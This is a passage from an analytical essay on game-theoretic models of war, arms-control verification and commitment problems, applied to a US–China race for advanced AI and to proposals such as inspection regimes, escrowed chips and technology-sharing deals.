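If a commitment problem causes a war, it is not obvious how the two sides can end it by agreement. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) found that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. In most cases, then, governments that had been unable to agree before the war agreed while both could still fight. Powell's account did not explain what had changed.

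In their model, two states with limited resources dispute a prize. In each period they may agree on how to divide it. Each then decides whether to attack without knowing whether the other will. A battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one of them to collapse. A state that attacks an unprepared opponent cannot collapse in that battle, so power shifts suddenly in favour of whoever strikes first. An agreement does not guarantee peace, because a state can accept its share and then use it to attack.

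Leventoğlu and Slantchev found that a large and rapid shift of this kind does not have to cause war. A state will give up the advantage of surprise if it expects a long enough war to follow. But the threat of a long war is hard to believe, because both states will want to settle as soon as they can. If talks would resume after only a few battles, a state may think a surprise attack is worth the risk. Fighting eventually uses up the resources that made an attack attractive, until even the threat of a short war is enough to deter an attack.

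In one example, two equal states have 30 units of resources each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle costs each side 1 unit and carries an 18% chance that one of them will collapse. If neither collapses, they fight 12 battles and make peace in the thirteenth period. The chance of both surviving that long is only about 9%, and by then they have used up 24 units between them, twice the value of the prize. If they then split the prize equally, each has 24 units, whereas either could have conceded the whole prize at the start and kept its 30. From the sixth period on, a credible threat to fight to the end would be enough to keep the peace, but neither state can make one because both know that they will settle in the thirteenth.

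This result limits what one can conclude from a forecast of a large power shift, but it does not contradict Powell's condition. That condition compares what each side could secure by force, including what would happen after the first attack. Two rivals with the same advantage from surprise may therefore face very different shifts, depending on how long the other side would keep fighting. If a follower in AI could make exploiting a lead harmful enough to the leader, the leader's promises would become more believable.

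It may be harder for a follower to do so than for the states in the model, where surprise gives an advantage for a single battle and, in the example, the two states are otherwise equally strong. The threats of a follower in lasting decline would weaken as the leader grew stronger, just when the follower needed them most. Leventoğlu and Slantchev expected their conclusions to apply to other kinds of power shift because the mechanism is the same, but they worked them out only for surprise attacks.

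### Whether such shifts are common

Powell had doubts about his own mechanism because it seems to require a very large shift in power, and states can often offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. A follower that expected the leader to pull ahead in AI might similarly buy more chips and prevent part of the expected shift. Powell thought theorists still needed to explain what causes such large, sudden shifts.

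The strongest statistical evidence he could cite came from American state politics. Democratic legislators, for example, were more likely to pass laws that made agency policies harder to change when they expected to lose control soon. Their behaviour resembles that of a declining state that uses force to secure an outcome while it can. But he thought this evidence had limited relevance to war, because legislative rules give great power to whichever party has a bare majority, so losing a few seats can cause a large shift in power. Relations between states have no equivalent rule.

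For armed conflict, he cited a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 civil wars chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. Wars were more likely to end when foreign support for one side changed, and in most cases the change did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This finding fits the idea that a sudden change in relative power affects whether two sides can agree, but it concerns how wars end more than how they begin.

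Powell acknowledged that no theorem shows that commitment problems explain long conflicts better than hidden information does. He described the decision to focus on commitment as a research "bet" based on limited evidence.

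## What inspection can and cannot do for each obstacle

Verification can help with hidden information and with some commitment problems, but not all of them. In Powell's models, conflict occurs even though both sides have complete information, so more information would not prevent it. However, inspectors can check what a state does as well as how strong it is, and some promises lack credibility only because nobody would notice in time if the state broke them.

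### Four worries of the declining side

A follower that fears a leader's growing power worries about how strong the leader is now, whether it is secretly breaking the agreement, what it intends, and what it will want once it is stronger. Inspectors can help with some of these worries far more than with others.

| What the follower wants to know | What inspectors can establish | What stays uncertain |
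|---|---|---|
| How strong is the leader now? | The number of its chips, the size of its data centres and the abilities of any system it shows them | Whether it has a better system or method that it has not shown |
| Is it secretly breaking the agreement? | Whether the sites they can reach comply | Whether other sites exist, and whether anyone would punish a breach |
| What does it intend? | How it behaves under the rules | Whether it behaves well only while it is vulnerable |
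| What will it want once it is stronger? | Nothing directly | Almost everything, though limits on its capabilities can make the answer matter less |

The information models concern the leader's present strength. Inspectors can do much to establish it, apart from the systems and methods that a developer keeps to itself. Secret breaches involve both obstacles. The follower does not know whether the leader is keeping its word, and this matters only because the leader might gain by breaking it.

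Intentions are harder to check. A leader that plans to exploit its strength later has reason to behave well until then, so inspectors may find the same clean record for a friendly leader and a hostile one. *Hedging for Better Bets* models states that do not know whether their interests conflict, and it offers a partial solution. If the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war, a hostile rising state has less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the power shift is large. Preventive war remains rational only when the two sides are bargaining and already know that their goals are incompatible. This is a large exception, since Fearon and Powell both start with two states that want the same prize.

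Inspectors cannot verify what a government will want once it is stronger, because the government has not yet decided. A sincere leader may lose office, and a large lead in AI may change what a government wants. Political change can also help adversaries reach agreements. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between them possible. But a willingness to sign now does not bind whoever governs later. Inspectors can check limits on the leading state's capabilities, so that its later wishes matter less.

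### How long a breach stays hidden

Cheating on an agreement usually benefits the cheater until someone discovers it, so much depends on the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery.

Suppose that in a hypothetical agreement, complying is worth 1 per period to the leader, and secretly cheating is worth 3. Once the other side discovers the breach, it punishes the leader, which receives 0.5 per period from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, complying forever is worth 10 today.

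| Detection lag | Value of cheating | Value of complying | Does inspection deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 7.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Two periods | 9.75 | 10 | Yes, barely |
| Three periods | 11.8 | 10 | No |

Only the detection lag differs between the rows. The leader's temptation and intentions are the same in each, but it can credibly promise to comply if inspectors would catch it within two periods and cannot if they would take three. Inspection therefore helps with commitment as well as information. A harsher punishment can only partly make up for slower inspection. Even if the cheater received nothing after discovery, it would still do better by cheating than by complying once the lag reached four periods.

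Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain of finding a breach. In this example, about a 44% chance of noticing it in each period is enough. A leader that went undetected for one period would face the same risk in the next.

Inspection deters cheating only if punishment follows discovery. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States typically avoids acting on an opponent's violations in order to protect negotiations, and keeps observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. The delay that matters to a cheater lasts until punishment begins, so in the illustration, a breach that inspectors found after one period would still be worthwhile if governments took two more periods to decide what to do.

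Some breaches also bring a lead that punishment cannot take away. Suppose the cheater's lead still gives it 2 per period after discovery. Cheating discovered after a single period is then worth 21, against 10 for complying, so the prospect of discovery after one period or later does not deter it. The other side would have to make compliance worth at least 2.1 per period, more than twice its original value. AI may produce such leads, because a government that completes a forbidden training run has a model that it can still copy and use under sanctions. Inspectors would have to notice the chips, buildings and power supply that the run required and stop it before it finished.

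Inspection also has to be better when cheating is more tempting. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that verification of an agreement on superintelligence could be far from perfect, because a race would be so dangerous that each state would rather hold back as long as the other did. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state with those payoffs does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The argument depends on both governments seeing the payoffs this way. A government that expected to win the race and keep control of the system might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, like the cheater in the illustration, and would need much closer inspection.

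### Attacks on suspicion

Powell's condition takes the coming shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts result from a state's decision to invest in its military. They found that peace prevails if everyone can see that decision. The declining side can threaten preventive war in response to any dangerously large investment, which deters the rising side from making one.

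A state that can hide its investment may be tempted to build up its strength secretly and present its rival with the result. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

In the example of the leader and the follower, the follower needs little evidence of cheating before attacking becomes its better choice. Suppose they share the benefits equally, and the follower can expect 0.45 per period from attacking now, as before. If the leader is secretly working on a system that will raise its chance of prevailing from 0.5 to 0.8 next period, a follower that doesn't attack will get 0.5 now and at most 0.28 in later periods, an average of about 0.30. If the leader has no such programme, the follower will keep getting 0.5. The follower therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above about 25%. At that level of suspicion, three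 out of four attacks would hit a leader that had kept its word.

Even imperfect inspection removes much of this danger. Suppose the follower puts the chance of a secret programme at 40%, which is enough to make it attack. If inspectors who would detect such a programme 80% of the time find nothing, the chance falls to about 12%, and the follower no longer has a reason to attack. The leader also has less reason to start a programme that inspectors would probably expose.

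An apparently pure commitment problem may therefore be partly an information problem. The follower fears a stronger leader, as in Powell's account, but it attacks because it cannot tell whether the leader is doing anything to become stronger. Better information helps by making the leader's promise not to arm believable.

This result holds only if the follower would carry out its threat. If the conflict would be as destructive as a nuclear war, the follower would have no reason to attack even after catching the leader, as explained earlier, so perfect visibility would not stop the leader from investing. Sabotage or a cyberattack might be a more believable threat, if it did enough damage to set the leader back.

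### When inspection exposes too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states are so seldom open with each other if openness keeps the peace. Arming is a puzzle for the same reason as war, since two states could agree on whatever division an arms race would produce and save what they would have spent on arms. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, because a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access to its territory.

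In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division of the benefits or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work secretly on a weapon. Let *k* be the cost of a period's work on the weapon, *λ* the chance that the work succeeds, and *τ* the chance that monitoring detects it if it does not. Let *S* be what the two sides save by keeping the deal, and *G* how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. A deal without inspectors can hold if

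*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining the weapon's advantage minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that the breach becomes known. It becomes known if monitoring detects the work, or if the work succeeds and the cheater reveals the weapon to gain from it. With inspectors, the same condition applies with a higher *τ* and a somewhat different punishment.

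Monitoring must therefore be good enough for the weapon in question. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons change the balance less when the state already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and don't look like civilian equipment.

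In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, however quickly one side could arm and however slowly the other could respond. Monitoring could then be perfect, so a cheater would be in the same position as a state that armed openly without a deal. The deal would therefore put the monitoring side at no new disadvantage, and it would save both sides the cost of arming. This is consistent with the illustration in which a lead survives discovery, because that illustration fixed the reward for compliance at 1. In the model, the monitoring side can offer more, and will do so if the alternative is worse.

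Coe and Vaynman also assume that a single period of secret work usually achieves little, which gives the monitoring side time to react. A sudden breakthrough in AI could violate that assumption. Their main results leave out false alarms. They expect a few to make little difference, but a high rate would make agreements harder to keep, because a state that complied might still be punished. Inspectors who had to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial computing might raise many false alarms.

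Inspectors usually learn something of military use. They might find a weakness in a base's defences, or recruit a spy. Inspection then improves the monitoring side's prospects in a conflict, and that side may be unable to promise credibly not to exploit the advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections meant to make one state's promise believable therefore undermine the other's.

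In the running example, suppose that inspections raise the monitoring side's chance of winning above 0.5. Once that chance passes about 0.56, the monitoring side expects more than half from conflict and will no longer respect an even split. The inspected side could offer a larger share, but no more than 0.55, because it could instead expel the inspectors and return to even odds, which are worth 0.45 to it. If inspections raised the monitoring side's chance above about 0.61, no division would satisfy both sides. The most open inspection that is still safe may reveal too little to deter cheating, in which case no agreement is possible.

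Coe and Vaynman tested the argument against three sets of negotiations. They blame the trade-off for the failure of weapons inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so monitoring them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

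The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a class of land-based missiles, show how a change in inspection procedure can help countries reach an agreement. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed in 1987, although both knew some violations might go unnoticed.

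The three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure reflects the size of a few rivalries and does not show how often the trade-off prevented agreements elsewhere. The cases are still good evidence that governments weighed this danger, because much of the argument rests on what officials wrote at the time.

For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses, where limiting the weapon is difficult without also limiting something valuable. Two features matter most: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. On this basis, *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but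 that states could control the development of superintelligence, which would need the very largest data centres. A government could keep its training computers separate from those that run military systems, so that inspectors saw only the training computers.

The December 2024 paper acknowledges that the task would become harder if developers could train such a system across many scattered sites or with far less computing. Separating the buildings would also not protect training methods, which may be the most valuable secret in a data centre. An AI version of the missile sensor would have to confirm how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model or the method.

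Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep its other findings secret. A government that infiltrated the third party could get those findings anyway.

### Disclosure that depends on a promise

The same difficulty can arise when a state wants to prove its strength. Normally, strong states that can prove their strength do so, and everyone then assumes that silent states are weak. Economists call this unravelling, and it can make hidden information harmless even when no one is forced to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case in which unravelling fails.

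In one example, a country makes an offer to another without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country also has a vulnerability in one of two places. The first country would lose more from a surprise attack on the wrong place than it could gain from one on the right place, so it will not attack on a guess. If the second country's army is strong, it could admit inspectors to prove this, but they would also discover the vulnerability. It therefore keeps them out, and if the first country thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and the two go to war.

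A strong leader in the running example would have a similar reason to refuse inspection. Proving its strength gained it only 0.05 when the two sides split the savings from peace equally, so it would be worse off if inspection also exposed a weakness that reduced its payoff by more than that.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side adopts a device that reveals its private information only if the other side's device is bound to reveal its own and to carry out the agreed settlement. Anyone who adopts a different device learns nothing and faces punishment. They proved that with such devices, any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could expect when the others punish it. That includes every such outcome in which no value is wasted, so war is avoidable in the example.

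They also worked out how computer programs could act as the devices. Each program simulates the other to see whether it would disclose and cooperate in return. Two programs simulating each other might never finish, so each occasionally cooperates without checking. This leaves a small opening for a cheater, which shrinks as the programs skip the check less often.

A side that shares its code also has to show that the code controls its behaviour, without letting the other side read its secrets from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. They acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment abilities that their result requires.

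The result is therefore an ideal standard, but it shows why inspectors cannot always solve the information problem on their own. The second country would prove its strength if the first could commit to not attacking the weak point, so here the commitment problem has to be solved before the information problem.

### Growth that breaks no rule

The claim that verification solves only the information problem holds best when the leader grows stronger without breaking any agreement. Suppose a treaty capped the size of training runs but did not restrict research on better methods, and the leader's researchers kept finding them. Inspectors would always find the leader in compliance, but the follower would still be in the position Powell described. A leader could also comply until its permitted chips and methods gave it enough of an advantage, then withdraw openly. Inspectors would notice at once,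 but that would help only if the follower could still respond effectively.

Verification can make an otherwise worthless promise believable when the dangerous shift in power has to come from forbidden work that inspectors can find before it succeeds. The detection lag and Debs and Monteiro's results both show this. How much verification can do for AI therefore depends on how much of a leader's growth an agreement limits, whether inspectors can check compliance without exposing other secrets, and whether a response could still undo the lead.

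More information can also make conflict more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* relaxes the usual assumption that states know what power shifts are coming. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in standard models, because states take their uncertainty into account.

A version of the running example shows why. Suppose neither side knows whether the leader's chance of prevailing will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 next period or stay at 0.5. A follower certain of the rise would attack, as before. If it thinks the rise is 50% likely, or anything up to about 60%, the leader can still offer it enough to prevent an attack. But if inspectors could find out in advance, then in the 50% case they would discover half the time that the rise was coming, and the follower would attack. A follower might still want to know,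 but a leader would have good reason to let inspectors check its compliance while keeping them away from evidence about what its next system might do.

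## Formal models applied to a race for advanced AI

Fearon's and Powell's models would fit a rivalry over almost any weapon or growing economy. Other researchers have modelled a race for advanced AI, or for a technology like it. They disagree about how hard an agreement would be, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a state would gain by winning.

### Promising not to dominate

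Patell and Guest consider a leader that gains a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to end a rival's existence as an independent state. They call ending the rival's independence "trampling" and a policy of not doing so "restraint". They ask what could make a promise of restraint credible.

A convincing signal is enough if the follower misjudges the leader's intentions. But if the leader would gain by breaking its word, it must make trampling less rewarding or impossible. Some signals help with both problems. For example, a public promise reveals something about a government's intentions and puts its reputation at risk.

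Advanced AI makes both tasks harder. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a signal sent today must remain credible to the follower after the leader has become far stronger. The leader's good behaviour before then is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards, and penalties may lose their force. If AI brings very rapid growth, a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to the government that has to forfeit it. They also describe a type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a player's type never changes, but a leader's wishes may change along with its government or its power.

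To find out which signals still work despite these difficulties, Patell and Guest adapt a game that Fearon designed to model threats. The leader is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing by using its advantage against the follower, or aggressive, meaning it gains a great deal. Only the leader knows its type. It sends a signal of restraint, which may reduce its own payoff, and the follower then attacks or waits. If the follower waits, the leader gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

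In the running example, conflict leaves each side 0.05 worse off than an even split of the prize. If a leader with a decisive advantage could take the whole prize, an aggressive leader would gain 0.5 by doing so instead of splitting it evenly, and the follower would lose 0.5.

Suppose the leader tries to prove its restraint by spending money it will never recover, and the follower attacks any leader that doesn't. A restrained leader would spend up to 0.05 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader would spend up to 0.55, because avoiding the attack also preserves its chance to gain 0.5 later. Because it has more to gain from being believed, the aggressive leader would match any payment a restrained leader was willing to make, and the follower would learn nothing from the payment. Spending can signal resolve, by contrast, because a resolved state cares more about the outcome and will pay more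 than an irresolute one.

A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise has a different effect. If the penalty exceeds 0.5, even an aggressive leader does better to keep its word. In the notation of the paper's appendix, the promise holds if

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*,

where *V*<sub>D</sub> is an aggressive leader's gain from dominance and *m* is the penalty. Both types make the same promise, so the follower never learns which one it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The penalty solves the commitment problem and leaves the hidden information hidden.

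Patell and Guest apply the same reasoning to four kinds of cost, a classification they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a gesture | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the damage exceeds the gain from dominance |
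| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the assets are worth more than the gain from dominance |

The rule that aggressive leaders will imitate restrained ones has an exception. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use. If the penalty for breaching an agreement were also large enough, only a restrained leader would accept the agreement, and accepting it would show that the leader was restrained.

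### How large a penalty could be

Damage to a government's reputation is probably much smaller than the condition requires. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how they treat it. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a government may prefer prosperity and goodwill to ruling the world as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible on its own.

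In escrow, a third party holds assets that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. The stake could in principle be any size, but it is hard to decide when to return the assets, because an aggressive leader could wait to get them back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could permanently house a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. However, a stake large enough to deter an aggressive leader might be politically impossible. A dominant leader might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

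They also consider devices that would work without a third party. A mechanism could lock a state's key military or financial systems if it detected that the state had struck first, though a false alarm might be disastrous. The leader could also give up the ability to attack by building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, or AI systems that refuse to help dominate another state. The follower would need to know that the leader had no other weapons or systems without those limits, so the commitment problem becomes a difficult verification problem. AI systems also help design their successors, so a limit on one generation would have to carry over to the next. Patell and Guest regard these ideas as speculative and far outside normal policy.

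A penalty also has to deter whoever governs when the advantage arrives. In a variant of the game, a restrained leader may turn aggressive before then. The follower waits only if the probability of this is at most the cost of conflict divided by the loss from being trampled, which is 0.05/0.5, or 10%, in the example. This assumes that an aggressive leader would always trample the follower. A penalty above 0.5 would deter that leader too, so the danger is a future government that values dominance more than the penalty's designers expected.

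### Why doubt about dominance helps

The game assumes that the leader will certainly obtain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think this assumption is much stronger than is realistic. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others.

In the example, the follower does better to wait as long as the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it against the follower is no more than 10%. If the leader is certain to gain the advantage, the follower must believe that the chance of the leader using it is 10% or less. If the follower puts the chance of an advantage at 25%, it can tolerate a 40% chance that the leader would use it. If it thinks the chance of an advantage is 10% or lower, it needs no reassurance. Measures too weak to reassure a rival that expects the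 leader to gain a decisive advantage might therefore be enough for a rival that doubts it. If the rival expects to catch up, the measures might also need to work for only a few years.

The margin shrinks if preventive action does little harm to the follower. If sabotage would stop the leader and lower the follower's payoff by only 0.01, the follower would act when the chance of being trampled exceeded 2%. Doubt may also fade as AI systems improve, just when the leader most needs its rivals to hold back.

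Restraint in this sense protects only a rival's survival. A leader that kept its promise could still use a smaller advantage to demand better terms, so Powell's condition might still predict conflict. A leader can more easily reassure a rival that it will survive than that it will keep its share.

### When knowledge of a rival's position makes a race safer

Uncertainty about a rival's strength may keep a state from attacking, but it may also change how carefully the state races. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled how carefully two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology such as advanced AI. In their model, neither state can attack the other or make an agreement.

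Each state starts with a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus enmity, which measures how bad it is to see the rival win. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

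The result also depends on decisiveness, which is how reliably better performance wins the race. At a decisiveness of 1, a state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time. At 6 it wins about 65%, and at 20 about 88%. Low decisiveness represents a field where luck matters a great deal, and high decisiveness represents one where researchers know what they need to do and the better-resourced team usually wins.

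Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know both capabilities with states that know only their own. The difference is easiest to see in the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 0.95. Their formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| Rival's capability | Each state knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
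|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0% |

A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability has to choose the same level of safety whatever that capability is. Once both capabilities are public, the leader can be careful if its rival is far behind. If the two are equal, each would gain by cutting safety slightly below the other's level, until neither has any. Making capabilities public therefore removes the risk when one side is far ahead, but greatly increases it when the two are equal.

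Which effect dominates depends mainly on decisiveness. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, states that know they are evenly matched gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because a weak state still fears being far behind. A state that didn't even know its own capability would be at least as careful as one that did.

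The 1950s race for long-range missiles illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States built up its arsenal quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Information can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the space race was close and led President Eisenhower to speed up a programme he had neglected. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. The model also concerns accidents, whereas the main result in the missile case was a larger arsenal.

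Two states may pass from one condition to the other as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the requirements were much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. If AI follows this pattern, publishing each side's position in the race could make it safer for years and then more dangerous near the end.

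In this model, a credible promise of restraint would lower enmity, which is close to 1 if a rival's victory would mean being trampled. In the middle row of the table, where the gap between the two states is 0.45, halving enmity from 0.9 to 0.45 would reduce the risk of disaster with public capabilities from 50% to zero, because the follower would no longer cut corners to avoid losing. Easing the commitment problem could thus prevent accidents as well as attacks.

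The model does not show that inspection would be harmful under an agreement. If states can respond to each other's conduct, the information that reveals a close race also lets them check that a rival has slowed down. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can raise welfare in this way, but leave agreements to other work. Their warning applies most directly to states that reveal their capabilities before agreeing on any limits.

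### Whether winning is worth the risk

The states in that model take large risks because each wants to win and neither can rely on the other to slow down. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states would not want to win if they understood what winning involved. It treats the race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

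The argument against racing starts from the main assumption of those who favour it, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage would have to come from a very sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to find ways of controlling the system. The few people who controlled the system would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

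Because of these dangers, the paper assigns racing alone a value of only 2, compared with 10 for mutual restraint. With these values, neither side is tempted to exploit the other's restraint, so inspection is easy.

The conclusion depends on the 2. If the other three payoffs from the paper's example stay the same, a higher value for racing alone changes how much trust a state needs:

| Value of racing alone | Chance that the rival holds back, needed for restraint |
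|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| More than 10 | No chance is high enough |

The argument therefore holds even with a good deal of error, and the paper is right that even a mild preference for mutual restraint would preserve it. Above 10, however, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would race even if certain that the other was holding back, so information about its rival's conduct would no longer persuade it to stop.

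The value stays below 10 because the paper assumes that states seek security above all, a view theorists call defensive realism. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing from dominance that it would not also get from safe mutual restraint. Even a perfectly safe victory would then be worth no more than 10, and any risk of war or loss of control lowers its value. In Patell and Guest's game, the same assumption would remove an aggressive leader's gain from dominance, so its promise would need no penalty. The paper therefore avoids the commitment problem by assumption and does not show how to solve it.

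One of the paper's examples shows how much inspection could achieve on this assumption. In it, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it first if the United States does not. A state that cares only about survival would build it. If an inspected agreement cut China's chance below 10%, the same state would hold back.

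Suppose instead that a government values dominance, and puts a safe victory at 20 and any other result of racing alone at 0. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of winning and keeping control, racing alone is worth 2. At 50%, racing alone is worth 10, the same as mutual restraint, and at 60% it is worth 12. A cautious government and a confident one could therefore face the same technology and the same inspectors, but only the cautious one would keep the agreement.

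The paper gives some evidence that such governments might exist. It quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and it argues that Russia and China would have good reason to worry about such plans. If they do worry, they already doubt that the United States seeks only security. A chief executive's statements are not government policy, but a rival that took them seriously would not accept the payoffs that the trust dilemma assumes.

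The payoffs could also change during an agreement. Supporters of a pause want time to make advanced AI safer, but success would raise the chance of winning and keeping control, and with it the temptation to race. A government that valued a safe victory at 20 might sincerely prefer restraint when its chance of success was 10%, then prefer racing ten years later when it was 60%. Its rival could foresee this, so the commitment problem would return unless the agreement also increased the penalty for breaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* offers little help with this problem, since it concedes that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when their survival is at stake.

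### A deal that rests on the threat to race

Each state in the trust dilemma chooses only once, so the game cannot show whether fear of what a rival will do next keeps an agreement in place. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies a race that continues over many periods. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to make weapons.

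In their model, a leader and a follower decide in each period whether to do research, which is costly and sometimes produces a discovery. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and may be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Both players know how far apart they are, but neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough requires.

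Stafford and Trager examine a deal in which the follower stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both return to racing permanently. No outside authority enforces the deal, so it lasts only if each side prefers keeping it to racing.

In one example, the deal works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the follower would rather race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. At a gap of three or more, the follower is so unlikely to catch up that its threat to race no longer persuades the leader to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when near-term discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would keep racing however far behind it was.

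Higher stakes can make this deal easier to keep. The example assumes that the loser of the race suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. If the loss is only 1, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. When accidents are damaging enough, a large gap may do no harm, since the leader will share its discoveries to prevent the follower's accidents. If near-term discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far behind may give up without any deal.

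Paying the follower not to race can fail where sharing technology works. Under a cash deal, the leader's advantage grows as it makes discoveries, until the follower would drop out even without payment. The leader would then stop paying. The follower, expecting this, would resume racing shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and the deal could unravel from the start. Unraveling is most likely when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to race. In Powell's terms, the leader makes its promise credible by giving up part of the shift in power.

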